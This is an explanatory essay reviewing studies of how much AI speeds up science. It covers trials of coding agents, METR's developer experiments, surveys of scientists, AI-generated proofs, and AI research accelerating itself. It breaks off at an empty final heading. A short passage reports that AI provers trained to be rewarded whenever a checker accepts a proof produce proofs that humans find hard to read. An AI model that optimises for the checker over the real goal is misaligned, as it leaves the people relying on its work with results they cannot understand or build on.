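Two of the three authors have ties to Anthropic. Maxim Massenkoff works there, and Nathan Wilmers took a paid position there during the study while on leave from MIT. MIT's business school paid for the research, and Anthropic supplied the accounts and the computing for the analysis. Anthropic would presumably prefer to report that its product leads to more papers, so the modest result is easier to believe than a large one would be.

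### Why early adopters look so productive

The 248 people who already used coding agents started 24% more projects and produced 27% more papers than the control group, and the AI grader scored their papers 0.28 standard deviations higher for quality. These figures alone don't establish that coding agents raise a researcher's output by a quarter.

People who choose a tool may differ from those who don't, even before they use it. This problem is called *selection*. Suppose 20 of the 100 researchers in a field write four papers a year and the other 80 write two. A new tool comes out that has no effect on output. Ten of the 20 prolific researchers adopt it because they like trying things, and so do ten of the other 80. The adopters average 3 papers a year and everyone else averages 2.25, so the adopters look 33% more productive.

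Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), the survey that preceded the trial, found that 39% of economists used coding agents, compared with 4% of education researchers. Researchers with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use them as those with typically female names, and researchers at top universities were 40% more likely to use them than others. The team adjusted for discipline and career stage, but it is much harder to adjust for good co-authors, a generous grant or a habit of working weekends.

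The timing also points to selection. Coding-agent users in that survey had posted about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than others in the same discipline and career stage. The survey ran in February and March 2026, but Claude Code only became a popular topic in late December. If many users took it up around then, they had written a good part of those papers without it.

Selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The early adopters used AI at every stage of their research, while the people with free access mostly used it for coding. The early adopters had also had more time to learn, and people who seek out a tool may be the ones whose work it suits best. The trial provides little evidence about how coding agents affect the early adopters, because they weren't in the lottery.

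### Is six months too short?

A social science project may need a year of data collection before there is anything to write about, so few of the extra projects could have become papers by the end of the six-month trial.

But coding agents should also have helped with projects already under way. Some participants must have had a paper that needed only a few more checks in March, or a journal's request for more analysis. Faster coding would have let them submit those papers sooner, and the trial counted resubmissions as well as new submissions. The lack of a clear increase in submissions therefore suggests that the immediate gain was small on average, though it is little evidence about the long run.

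Whether the extra projects get finished depends on what limits the researcher. Suppose a researcher used to start and finish two projects a year, and now starts 14% more, or 2.28. If coding was her bottleneck, she may in time finish 2.28 a year as well. If writing is her bottleneck, she still finishes two, and her unfinished projects increase by 0.28 a year. She might still benefit by dropping the weakest projects, which would improve the quality of her papers without increasing their number.

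A survey after two years could distinguish between these possibilities, but the comparison is getting weaker. Among respondents not offered free access, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March to 40% in October. If that continues, the control group will soon be using AI about as much as everyone else.

### METR's trials with programmers

METR studied programmers, whose work resembles some of what researchers do. In its first trial, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR reported that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the AI tools of that time were much weaker than today's.

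The lasting lesson is that self-reports of time saved can be wrong. Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI was speeding them up. The overestimate of 40 percentage points mentioned earlier means they believed AI had cut their time by roughly a fifth. Perhaps correcting a model's code feels less tiring than writing code, and people mistake less effort for less time.

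METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time AI appeared to help. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), which are task speedups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect.

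In February 2026 METR called these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Most of the benefit can go unmeasured if developers leave the tasks that AI speeds up most out of a trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take 9 hours each and two take 2 hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the developer leaves those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

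The study had other problems, including the timing difficulty mentioned earlier. One developer never finished any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier for developers to decline to take part. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimate, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how large. One reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for the missing tasks and developers. It deliberately used assumptions that favour high speedups and estimated a speedup of about 20%.

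METR has considered randomizing access to AI by person instead of by task, so that participants could not hold back the tasks that suit AI best. The social science trial used this design. But METR warned that the design would make enthusiasts harder to recruit, and the 248 keenest users in the social science trial were outside the random assignment.

### Hours saved and hypotheses waiting

In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues, 2026). The study draws on 15 million interactions with Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and survey responses from 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

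Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 40-hour week, they would now do what once took about 47 hours, a speedup of about 1.18 times. That is much smaller than most speedups people report for single tasks, but over a year it adds up to about eight extra weeks of work.

The scientists also said they spent substantial time checking what AI produced. If they did not subtract this time from their estimated savings, the real gain is smaller than they reported.

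Because calculations and analysis had become quicker, physical experiments and the validation of results now held projects back more. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Many of these scientists seem to be in the position of the laboratory described earlier, which had 500 ideas and could test only 50. The scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions, which might raise the share of ideas that work but make the results less interesting.

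The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which had the advantage that they didn't have to be customers of any particular AI company. But people who have time to join survey panels may not be typical, and heads of large laboratories are probably rare among them. Nobody checked the seven hours against timesheets.

### How 1,819 scientists use ChatGPT

OpenAI's study, published in November 2026, is better evidence of how scientists use AI than of how much they gain from it. Liao and colleagues analysed the messages of 1,819 scientists in a programme that gives academics free access to ChatGPT. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the study covered 580,186 messages sent between August 20 and September 22.

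Reading and learning made up 27.7% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication another 26.9%. Only 0.4% were requests for AI to carry out a research project from start to finish. These percentages don't measure how much work AI did, since one request for a whole project might replace a hundred smaller ones. Still, these scientists mostly used AI to multiply their own work rather than replace it. They followed nearly a third of their requests by asking the model to clarify, check or revise something.

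About 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, counting anyone who sent at least three messages about them. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 智东西, breaks these messages down by who supplied the idea. The scientist supplied the starting point in about 71% of them, bringing a specific question in about 35% and an existing idea to improve in about 36%. In about 23%, the scientist asked ChatGPT to propose a question. The remaining 6% or so fitted neither group. Liao and colleagues report that scientists often asked AI for suggestions while they were still looking for a direction, but usually supplied the idea themselves once they were working out a particular question.

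An automatic classifier produced these counts. To protect privacy, no person read the messages, so nobody could check whether the classifier had sorted them correctly. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that Liao considers it an open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers.

The figure that attracted the most attention came from a separate survey of 251 of the participants. They estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would take 1.9 times as long without AI, averaged over eight kinds of research work. The estimate was highest for coding, at nearly 3 times, and was about 2 times for developing ideas.

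Several things suggest that 1.9 overstates the gain. The participants had applied for access to ChatGPT and agreed to answer questions about AI, so few were sceptics. The estimate also covers the work people do now that they have AI, including some they would never have done by hand, so it is closer to METR's uplift on new tasks, which exceeds the gain in value. About 45% of the respondents said that time spent checking or correcting answers limited the value of AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the estimate altogether, because people, especially AI enthusiasts, judge their own productivity badly.

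The survey also asked respondents to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and 72% expected AI to bring it forward by at least three years. That implies a progress multiplier of at least 10/7, or about 1.4. The other 28% expected a smaller gain, even though they were keen enough to join the programme. Asked what holds back their research, 52% named a lack of time or staff and 44% a lack of funding. AI can help directly with the lack of time or staff, but it doesn't provide money for equipment.

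### Testimony of tenfold gains

Some researchers report far larger gains. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in an essay that AI has already made academic research ten times more productive (summarised by Velikov in *AI Is Already 10x-ing Academic Research. How Do We Get to 100x?*). Hall gave Claude Code to about ten research fellows around the world, and says they produced more substantive work in two months than could previously have been done in a year.

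His most concrete example is a study of voting by mail that he published in 2020. Claude Code collected the data from state websites, reran the statistics, extended the analysis and drafted a paper in under an hour. The original work took months. Claude Code reproduced all 12 published estimates exactly. A doctoral student then collected the data by hand, and the two datasets had a correlation above 0.99.

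This shows that an agent can carry out a whole statistical study quickly when somebody has already designed it. Hall and his colleagues had found the question, worked out which counties to compare and shown that the comparison was informative. They had also published the answers, so everyone knew what a correct result should look like. For a new study, somebody would have to do the design work first, and checking would take much longer without published answers. The hour also excludes the time the student spent on the audit.

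The claim about the fellows is harder to assess. Doing a year's work in two months is a sixfold speedup, or more if they produced more than a year's worth. But there was no control group, and ten energetic fellows might have got a lot done without AI. The comparison relies on Hall's own estimate of what would have been possible before.

A newer example is Hall's grants programme for research on AI and politics. Hall (2026), *Claude goes on strike, and other results from our Fall Grants program*, reports that the first grantees delivered their projects in six weeks. One of them took a test that Hall's team had built to see whether AI models would help authoritarian governments, and extended it to requests for help in harming a particular person. Extending a test is quicker than inventing one, and a six-week deadline attracts projects that can be finished in that time. The physicist Schwartz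 deliberately made the same kind of choice when he began looking for problems that suited Claude.

Hall thinks that people are now the bottleneck. He put the materials for his replication online for anyone to build on, and 70 people made copies. When he had Claude look through the copies, virtually none contained any substantive new work, even though these people had a tool offering a tenfold gain and a finished example to follow. Hall blames incentives, since journals and tenure committees don't reward such work.

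### How all the figures could be true

The studies measured different things:

| Who | What was compared | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 960 social scientists, by lottery | Papers produced in six months | 1.04 (0.94 to 1.15) |
| The same | Projects started in six months | 1.14 |
| Developers in early 2025, by lottery | Speed on a programming task | 0.84 |
| Developers in late 2025, by lottery | Speed on a programming task | 1.04 to 1.2, unreliable |
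| 637 scientists, own estimate | Work done in a 40-hour week | About 1.2 |
| 251 ChatGPT users, own estimate | Speed, averaged over eight kinds of work | 1.9 |
| Hall, own estimate | Output of a group he chose and led | 6 to 10 |

Apart from those for programmers, nearly all of these figures could be true of a single hypothetical scientist. In a 40-hour week, she spends 32.2 hours on things that AI doesn't speed up, such as teaching students to use equipment, interviewing people and arguing with co-authors. In the other 7.8 hours, she does work that would have taken 14.8 hours without AI. That work includes rerunning an old analysis on new data, which takes her 12 minutes instead of 2 hours.

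AI made the researcher's old analysis ten times faster. All the work she does with AI would take 14.8 hours without it and now takes 7.8, a speedup of 1.9. Over the whole week, AI saves her seven hours, so she gets through 47 hours of work in 40, a speedup of 1.18. She spends the seven hours starting a new project, which needs data that a government agency will send next spring. After six months, she has started more projects than before and published the same number of papers.

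The figures also come from different groups of people. Hall chose work that suits AI and led people who were eager to use it. The social scientists in the trial had not yet adopted coding agents, and most still weren't using one regularly six months later. A tool can help a group like Hall's a great deal and still do little for the average scientist in the trial.

The figures are compatible, but they may not be accurate, because most of them rest on people's own estimates. A speedup of 1.9 means that AI cuts the time for a task by 47%. If the imaginary scientist overestimates the time she saves by as much as METR's developers did, AI really cuts it by only 7%. The work she does in 7.8 hours with AI would then take her 8.4 hours without it, so she saves about 40 minutes a week instead of seven hours. This correction is probably too large, because the developers were using the AI of early 2025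 on projects they knew well. Nobody has yet timed scientists with and without today's tools to measure how much smaller it should be.

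## Whether more output means more knowledge

Most of the gains in the last section are researchers' own estimates. Paper counts are easier to check, and several large studies use them, but knowledge may not grow as fast as the number of papers.

A *paper* is a document that may contain several results or none. A *result* is something true that nobody had established before. It becomes *usable knowledge* when the people who need it can find it, have good reason to trust it, and understand it well enough to apply it. These counts differed greatly in OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) counts 372 open problems in the 722 papers, but most of the papers were so hard to read that mathematicians could immediately build on far fewer than 372 results.

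### How everyone can gain while science gains less

Suppose ten researchers each study a different question, and each has a 30% chance of answering it within a year. On average, they answer three questions and write three papers. Then an AI tool comes out that works on only one question, for which there is plenty of data. Anyone who uses it has an 80% chance of answering that question, so all ten researchers switch to it. They now average eight papers a year instead of three, and each researcher is better off, but all eight papers answer the same question. The second paper is a useful check on the first, but the eighth adds very little.

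Competition for journal space has a similar effect. If a journal has room for 100 of its 1,000 submissions, an author who sends two papers instead of one nearly doubles their chance of having at least one accepted. If everyone sends two, the journal still publishes 100, and its reviewers have twice as much to read.

### Crowding around data

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, looked for crowding in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which research had used AI. Measured against human experts' judgments, the model scored 0.875, where 1 means no missed papers and no false alarms. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

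Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

To measure the range of topics, another program turned each paper into a list of 768 numbers, which act as coordinates that place papers on similar topics close together. The *knowledge extent* of a batch of papers is the distance from its centre to the farthest paper. The typical extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues think that AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data, where they build on a few popular papers and take little notice of each other's work.

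Scientists chose whether to use AI, so selection could explain much of the threefold difference in output, as it could for the early adopters of coding agents. The definition of an AI user may also exaggerate the difference. In the 2024 preprint of the same title, the career analysis counts scientists as AI users if they have published an AI paper. Suppose 1% of papers use AI, regardless of who writes them. Someone who writes 30 papers has a 26% chance of writing at least one AI paper, compared with 3% for someone who writes three. AI users would therefore look much more productive even if AI made no difference. The advantage persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they concede that they can't fully establish the cause.

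Comparing AI papers with other papers also isn't enough to tell whether AI narrows science as a whole. Papers that share any one method, such as X-ray imaging, probably cover less ground than papers drawn from all methods. And AI papers add to the rest of the literature, so science as a whole covers fewer topics only if scientists drop other topics when they take up AI, which the comparison can't show.

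Most of the AI in the study was also older than ChatGPT and needed large datasets. The study found the same pattern in its early data on language models, but these models can help with topics that have no dataset.

AlphaFold, which learned from a very large dataset, seems to have led biologists to study a wider range of proteins. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one, but found no such shift so far in early drug development. Whether a tool crowds researchers into the same topics may therefore depend on whether it works only where data are plentiful or can fill gaps in the data.

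### Good writing as a sign of quality

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To learn what AI writing looks like, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared its word choices with the originals. They counted an author as an adopter from their first paper whose abstract looked AI-assisted. The team then compared the change in adopters' output with the change for similar authors who had not adopted AI.

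AI adoption was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (mostly social science). The increase was 43 to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24 to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This difference makes sense if AI mainly saved time on writing, since writing in a second language takes longer.

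Anthropic's randomised trial found only 3.5% more papers, but it tested a coding agent, and both groups could already use chatbots for writing. The preprint figures may also be too high, because the study can detect adoption only when somebody posts a paper. If people post papers in bursts, their first AI-assisted paper will often come early in a busy period, and the following months will look productive whatever tools they use. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

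One study found that AI has reversed the link between complex writing and later publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among papers written without AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to be published this way, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern.

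Suppose 20 of 100 papers are strong, and that 16 of the strong papers and 24 of the weak ones are well written. Someone who reads only well-written papers has to read an average of 2.5 to find a strong one. If AI makes all 100 papers well written, that average rises to five. If it also doubles the number of weak papers, the average rises to nine. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will start judging papers by the author's reputation or university instead. That would harm many of the people AI has helped with their English.

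The study's evidence on reading is more encouraging, because AI search doesn't seem to send everyone to the same famous papers. In February 2023 Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine, Bing. After that, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often compared with visitors from Google, and also found newer and less-cited papers. Adopters' reference lists changed only slightly in the same direction, with cited works about four and a half months newer.

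### Looking for an acceleration

If AI had greatly sped up research by 2025, papers should show signs of it. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, the economist James Brand (2026) looked for such signs in arXiv's records and the full text of about 70,000 papers.

The number of papers in arXiv's AI category more than quadrupled in recent years, while other fields grew at most slightly faster than before. Among authors who had already posted papers before 2020, papers per person rose sharply, but almost all of the increase disappeared when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors. For example, if two people who each write two papers a year start putting both their names on all four, each person's count doubles while the total number of papers stays the same.

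Larger teams may also explain part of the increase that Kusumegi and colleagues found. If AI users joined more teams than other researchers did, they could be listed on more papers without much increase in the total number of papers.

Papers didn't contain more theorems, figures or tables than before either. Brand also had AI models check 4,800 proofs. There seemed to be slightly more mistakes that AI can catch in 2025 than in earlier years, including simple slips in algebra. There should have been fewer if authors had been checking their proofs with AI before posting them, so Brand suspects that many weren't.

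These are one person's quick checks, and they can't detect better ideas or research inside companies. They also predate OpenAI's October release, which added results on 372 problems in one day. Still, they are good evidence that AI had not multiplied most fields' published output by the end of 2025, regardless of how fast researchers felt they were working.

### The argument that AI could slow science

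In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) go further and argue that AI may slow progress.

*The number of papers has grown much faster than scientific progress.* About 500 times as many papers were published in 2015 as in 1900. But when Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, the scientists rated earlier and later ones about equally important. Other measures also suggest a slowdown, but none is reliable. For example, one that uses citations to identify disruptive papers doesn't count AlphaFold's as disruptive. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a slowdown in total progress is less clear than a slowdown relative to the number of papers and researchers. Their argument depends only on the relative slowdown, which is hard to dispute.

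The sheer number of papers is itself one cause of slow progress. When more papers appear than scientists can read, they turn to well-known ones and overlook new ideas. Universities also reward people for publishing often, which discourages risky work. Narayanan and Kapoor compare producing papers faster to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

But progress may have slowed because the easy discoveries are gone. If each new discovery takes more work than the last, science needs the extra labour AI can provide. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that new fields keep opening up easy problems. Jones's finding that inventors start later and work in larger teams favours the view that discoveries are getting harder, though both explanations could be true. AI can also work on problems that people neglect. Gemini worked through 700 Erdős problems, treating obscure and famous ones alike.

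*AI adds errors faster than science removes them.* Researchers are often poor programmers, and reviewers rarely look at their code. Narayanan and Kapoor cite errors in the use of machine learning that affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. They also cite a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, which found that none produced a clinically useful tool.

This premise has weakened the most since 2025. AI can now rerun thousands of published analyses and find most of the known errors in a paper. But someone has to use these tools and act on what they find. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that error-finding AI could be part of the solution if journals and funders rewarded its use, and Brand's proofs suggest that not all authors will use it unprompted.

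*A wrong theory can survive if its predictions are accurate.* Astronomers who believed that the planets circle the Earth kept their predictions accurate by adding small extra circles, called epicycles. A flexible AI model can similarly keep any theory's predictions accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a model trained on 10 million orbits that predicted new ones very well without learning the law of gravity.

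A prediction error can be a valuable clue that a theory is wrong. Johannes Kepler gave up circular orbits partly because his best circular model misplaced Mars by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. A model flexible enough to fit the observations anyway would have hidden that clue. But theorists can also use an accurate AI model to measure how much their theory fails to explain, and use equation discovery to search for a short formula that fits the same data. The danger of missing clues is greatest in fields where people stop looking for an explanation once the predictions are good enough.

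*Progress requires human understanding.* Narayanan and Kapoor take an example from the mathematician William Thurston, who as a young man proved many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. His papers were hard to follow, and with the famous problems solved, there was little credit left to win. Students stopped entering the field, although plenty of interesting questions remained. AI could discourage people from entering many fields at once in the same way.

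A reader of the essay objected that it is about AI like the language models of July 2025, while the predictions it criticises are about much more powerful future systems. AI has improved a great deal since then, which makes errors easier to find but also papers easier to produce.

### Pressure on peer review

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes five stages in solving a mathematical problem: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to accept and use it, and working it into the standard theory that textbooks teach. AI speeds up the early stages most, so unfinished work piles up at the later ones, a problem Tao calls "proof indigestion".

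Tao describes the second round of First Proof, a test in which mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. For seven of them, expert referees judged that at least one AI solution needed no more than minor revisions. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Journals depend on volunteer experts to judge such work, and training more experts costs far more.

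Some submissions also cite papers that don't exist. Jimenez and colleagues report that such citations became common enough for arXiv to publicise sanctions. They warn that false results can enter the literature, spread to other papers and end up in the training data of future AI systems.

Journals could respond by using AI for reviewing too. Tao would let them automatically send back papers with poor verification, missing credit to earlier work or confusing explanations, which would save experts' time. Lean can already check whether a proof is correct if it has a formal version. Judging whether a result matters is harder to automate. Jimenez and colleagues point out that journals and funders that naively use AI to evaluate papers and grant proposals may reward whatever resembles past work.

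Tao thinks that human referees should stay. To limit submissions, he proposes that nobody should publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, correct talk on it to experts. An author who has to understand every paper can't submit hundreds of them. But a strict version of this rule would also keep out many true results, unless there was somewhere else to put correct proofs that nobody can explain.

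### Understanding and the illusion of it

People can know that something is true without understanding it. In *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026), Kevin Buzzard says that understanding a result means making it "fit in your brain" well enough to work it out again from the main idea. Someone who understands a result can also say when it would fail and how to adapt it to a similar problem.

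In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned that AI can make scientists think they understand more than they do. They described three "illusions of understanding". Under an illusion of *explanatory depth*, scientists mistake getting accurate answers from an AI system for understanding why the answers are right. Under an illusion of *exploratory breadth*, they think they are considering every hypothesis worth testing, but consider only those that AI can help them test. Under an illusion of *objectivity*, they think an AI tool has no point of view, though it reflects its training data and its builders' choices.

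The crowding that Hao and colleagues describe could create an illusion of breadth, because a field can look productive while nobody notices the questions that lack data. In peer review, the danger is an illusion of objectivity, since an AI reviewer's scores may look neutral even if they are biased towards conventional work.

Messeri and Crockett's article was mainly a warning, supported by older research on how people overestimate their knowledge. It didn't measure how often scientists using AI have these illusions. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that evaluations of AI tools should measure understanding as well as speed. For example, researchers could read the research on a topic with or without an AI summary, then explain it from memory and use what they learned to solve a new problem.

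### A correct proof that nobody understands

The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed every check but came without a paper, which makes it an unusually clear example of the difference between knowing that a result is true and understanding it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge has admitted his figure of 250,000 pages was a joke. The true length is about 60,000 pages, so the referee imagined earlier would need about five years to read the proof instead of 20.

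If the Riemann hypothesis were proved, mathematicians could use the result at once. They have already shown that if the hypothesis is true, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is wrong by less than (√x ln x)/(8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. Anyone could then rely on this limit without reading the proof, just as a biologist can use a protein shape from AlphaFold without knowing how the model found it.

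Mathematicians still don't know why the hypothesis is true, and many of them wanted a proof mainly to learn why. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines that a machine had produced a valid but incomprehensible proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true, but would still have had to discover everything that made its proof important. Andrew Wiles's proof, completed a few years later, linked two distant areas of mathematics, and others have been extending that link ever since.

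In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that nothing counts as a proof unless people can share it, follow it and learn from it. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since the limit on primes holds either way. But the Lean code does lack an argument that people can share, follow and learn from.

Mathematicians openly admit that they don't understand the Riemann proof, so it doesn't create an illusion of explanatory depth. A smoothly written explanation could be more misleading. Tao notes that human authors usually leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which help readers see where to slow down. AI can remove these signs and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

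AI proofs may also be harder to learn from than they need to be. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured how much formal proofs save by proving something once and reusing it, as a share of the most they could save. Human-written proofs in Mathlib achieved 73% of the possible savings, and AI-written proofs 31%. The reusable pieces are often what other mathematicians take away from a proof. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) blames training that rewards a model whenever the proof checker accepts its proof, whether or not anyone can read it. If so, developers could make AI proofs easier to learn from by also rewarding readability.

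### Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample

Understanding a result takes more than checking that it is correct, as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows. The counterexample is a map defined by three formulas in three variables. It is reversible near every point but sends three different inputs to the same output. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that people could check that the counterexample was correct but wanted to "be able to tell a story".

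In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao first explains why the counterexample looked like a miracle. The determinant of such a map could have about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them must cancel. The three formulas that define the map have at most 120 adjustable coefficients each, far too few to expect the terms to cancel by luck.

Other mathematicians had already found a geometric explanation, which Tao rewrote in simpler terms. It starts with the fact that different pairs of polynomials can have the same product. Multiplying z − 1 by z² − 5z + 6 gives a cubic polynomial with roots 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying z − 2 by z² − 4z + 3 gives the same cubic, and so does multiplying z − 3 by z² − 3z + 2. Any of the three roots can come from the linear factor, with the other two coming from the quadratic, so nobody can tell from the cubic alone which pair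 produced it.

But someone who knows roughly which two factors were multiplied can recover them exactly. If the linear factor was close to z − 1, its root must be the product's root near 1. This works as long as the two factors don't share a root, and Tao imposes a condition that prevents them from sharing one. Multiplication is then reversible near every pair of factors but not overall, as a counterexample requires.

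The remaining difficulty is that the conjecture is about ordinary space, while the set of allowed pairs is a curved surface in a higher-dimensional space. Tao cuts this set down to three dimensions by keeping only the pairs whose product meets one further condition. There are essentially three kinds of condition, and for one of them the resulting set is ordinary three-dimensional space in different coordinates. Tao proves this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

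The explanation reduces what looked like a coincidence with 1,300 parts to one surprising fact. It also suggests questions that nobody could have got from the three formulas alone, such as whether products of other polynomials give more counterexamples, and whether anything similar could work in two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open.

Tao posted this two days after the counterexample became public, and used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations. AI can therefore speed up discovery and also, at least for experts, understanding. But the same may not be true of the Riemann proof, which is 17 million lines long, while the counterexample fits in three.

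Human experts have begun to work through longer AI proofs too. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by October they had worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. In Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Jack Thorne discusses the proof of the full hypothesis after giving a talk on it in Cambridge.

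Tao expects AI to speed up the last stage, working results into standard theory, less than any other. Such predictions can quickly prove wrong. In July, Buzzard told Roytburg that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, and the Riemann proof appeared four months later.

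## AI research speeding up itself, and the effect on forecasts

AI researchers who find a better way to train models can use the resulting model to look for the next improvement, whereas finding a better drug doesn't make a biology laboratory work faster. A gain in AI research this year can therefore enlarge the gain next year, so the size of the multiplier matters more there than in other fields.

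### Why AI research suits AI

Most AI research happens on computers, where researchers write code, run training and compare results. According to 新智元, specialists in AI and machine learning make up 1.2% of the world's scientists but account for 15.2% of the research sessions with Claude Code in Anthropic's data. In *How agents are transforming work*, OpenAI reports that median use of its coding agent in the research department grew 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, more than in any other department. Staff at AI companies don't pay for the agents they use, so heavy use is only weak evidence that the agents help.

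The experiments are digital too, but testing a new training method means training models with it, which takes many expensive chips. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so the most informative tests are often the most expensive. AI researchers need computing power (or *compute*) for their experiments, as biologists need cell cultures and astronomers need telescopes.

A recent episode at OpenAI suggests that compute is scarce. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model because of early signs that it could be dangerously good at hacking, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over the next week, the compute allocated to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips, though those may have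 been less valuable.

### From researcher uplift to a progress multiplier

A simple way to combine people and chips is a *Cobb-Douglas function*:

progress = labour^a × compute^(1 − a)

Labour here includes the work of both people and AI. If the two inputs carry equal weight, a is 0.5, and four times as much labour with the same compute doubles progress, since √4 = 2. This is the geometric mean, or theta = 0 in the terms used earlier. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If theta is −1, compute holds progress back much more:

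| Researcher uplift | Progress, equal weights | Progress, Greenblatt's weights | Progress, theta = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.6 | 2.0 |

The three formulas give similar answers for an uplift of 2 and very different ones for an uplift of 100. We therefore can't learn much from today's companies about which formula will hold once AI does most of the research.

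When a larger share of experiments succeeds, researchers get more out of the same chips, just as they do with scarce laboratory time. But an AI system that only writes code faster will soon leave its users waiting for chips.

### What a multiplier does to dates

Suppose an AI system is 24 months away at the old pace of research. With a constant progress multiplier of 1.5, it arrives in 16 months. If the multiplier instead climbs evenly from 1 to 3 before it arrives, the average is 2, and the system arrives in 12 months.

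A forecaster who checks three months into the second case will measure a multiplier of 1.5, with 3.75 months' worth of progress complete. If the forecaster assumes that the multiplier will stay at 1.5, the remaining 20.25 months' worth should take another 13.5 months, for a total of 16.5 months. That is four and a half months too long, even though the measurement was correct.

These calculations apply the multiplier to all progress. But some progress comes from training AI models on more chips, and better coding agents don't speed up the construction of chip factories. If half of the expected progress comes from extra chips that arrive at the old rate, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress makes total progress only 1.5 times as fast.

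### Early estimates

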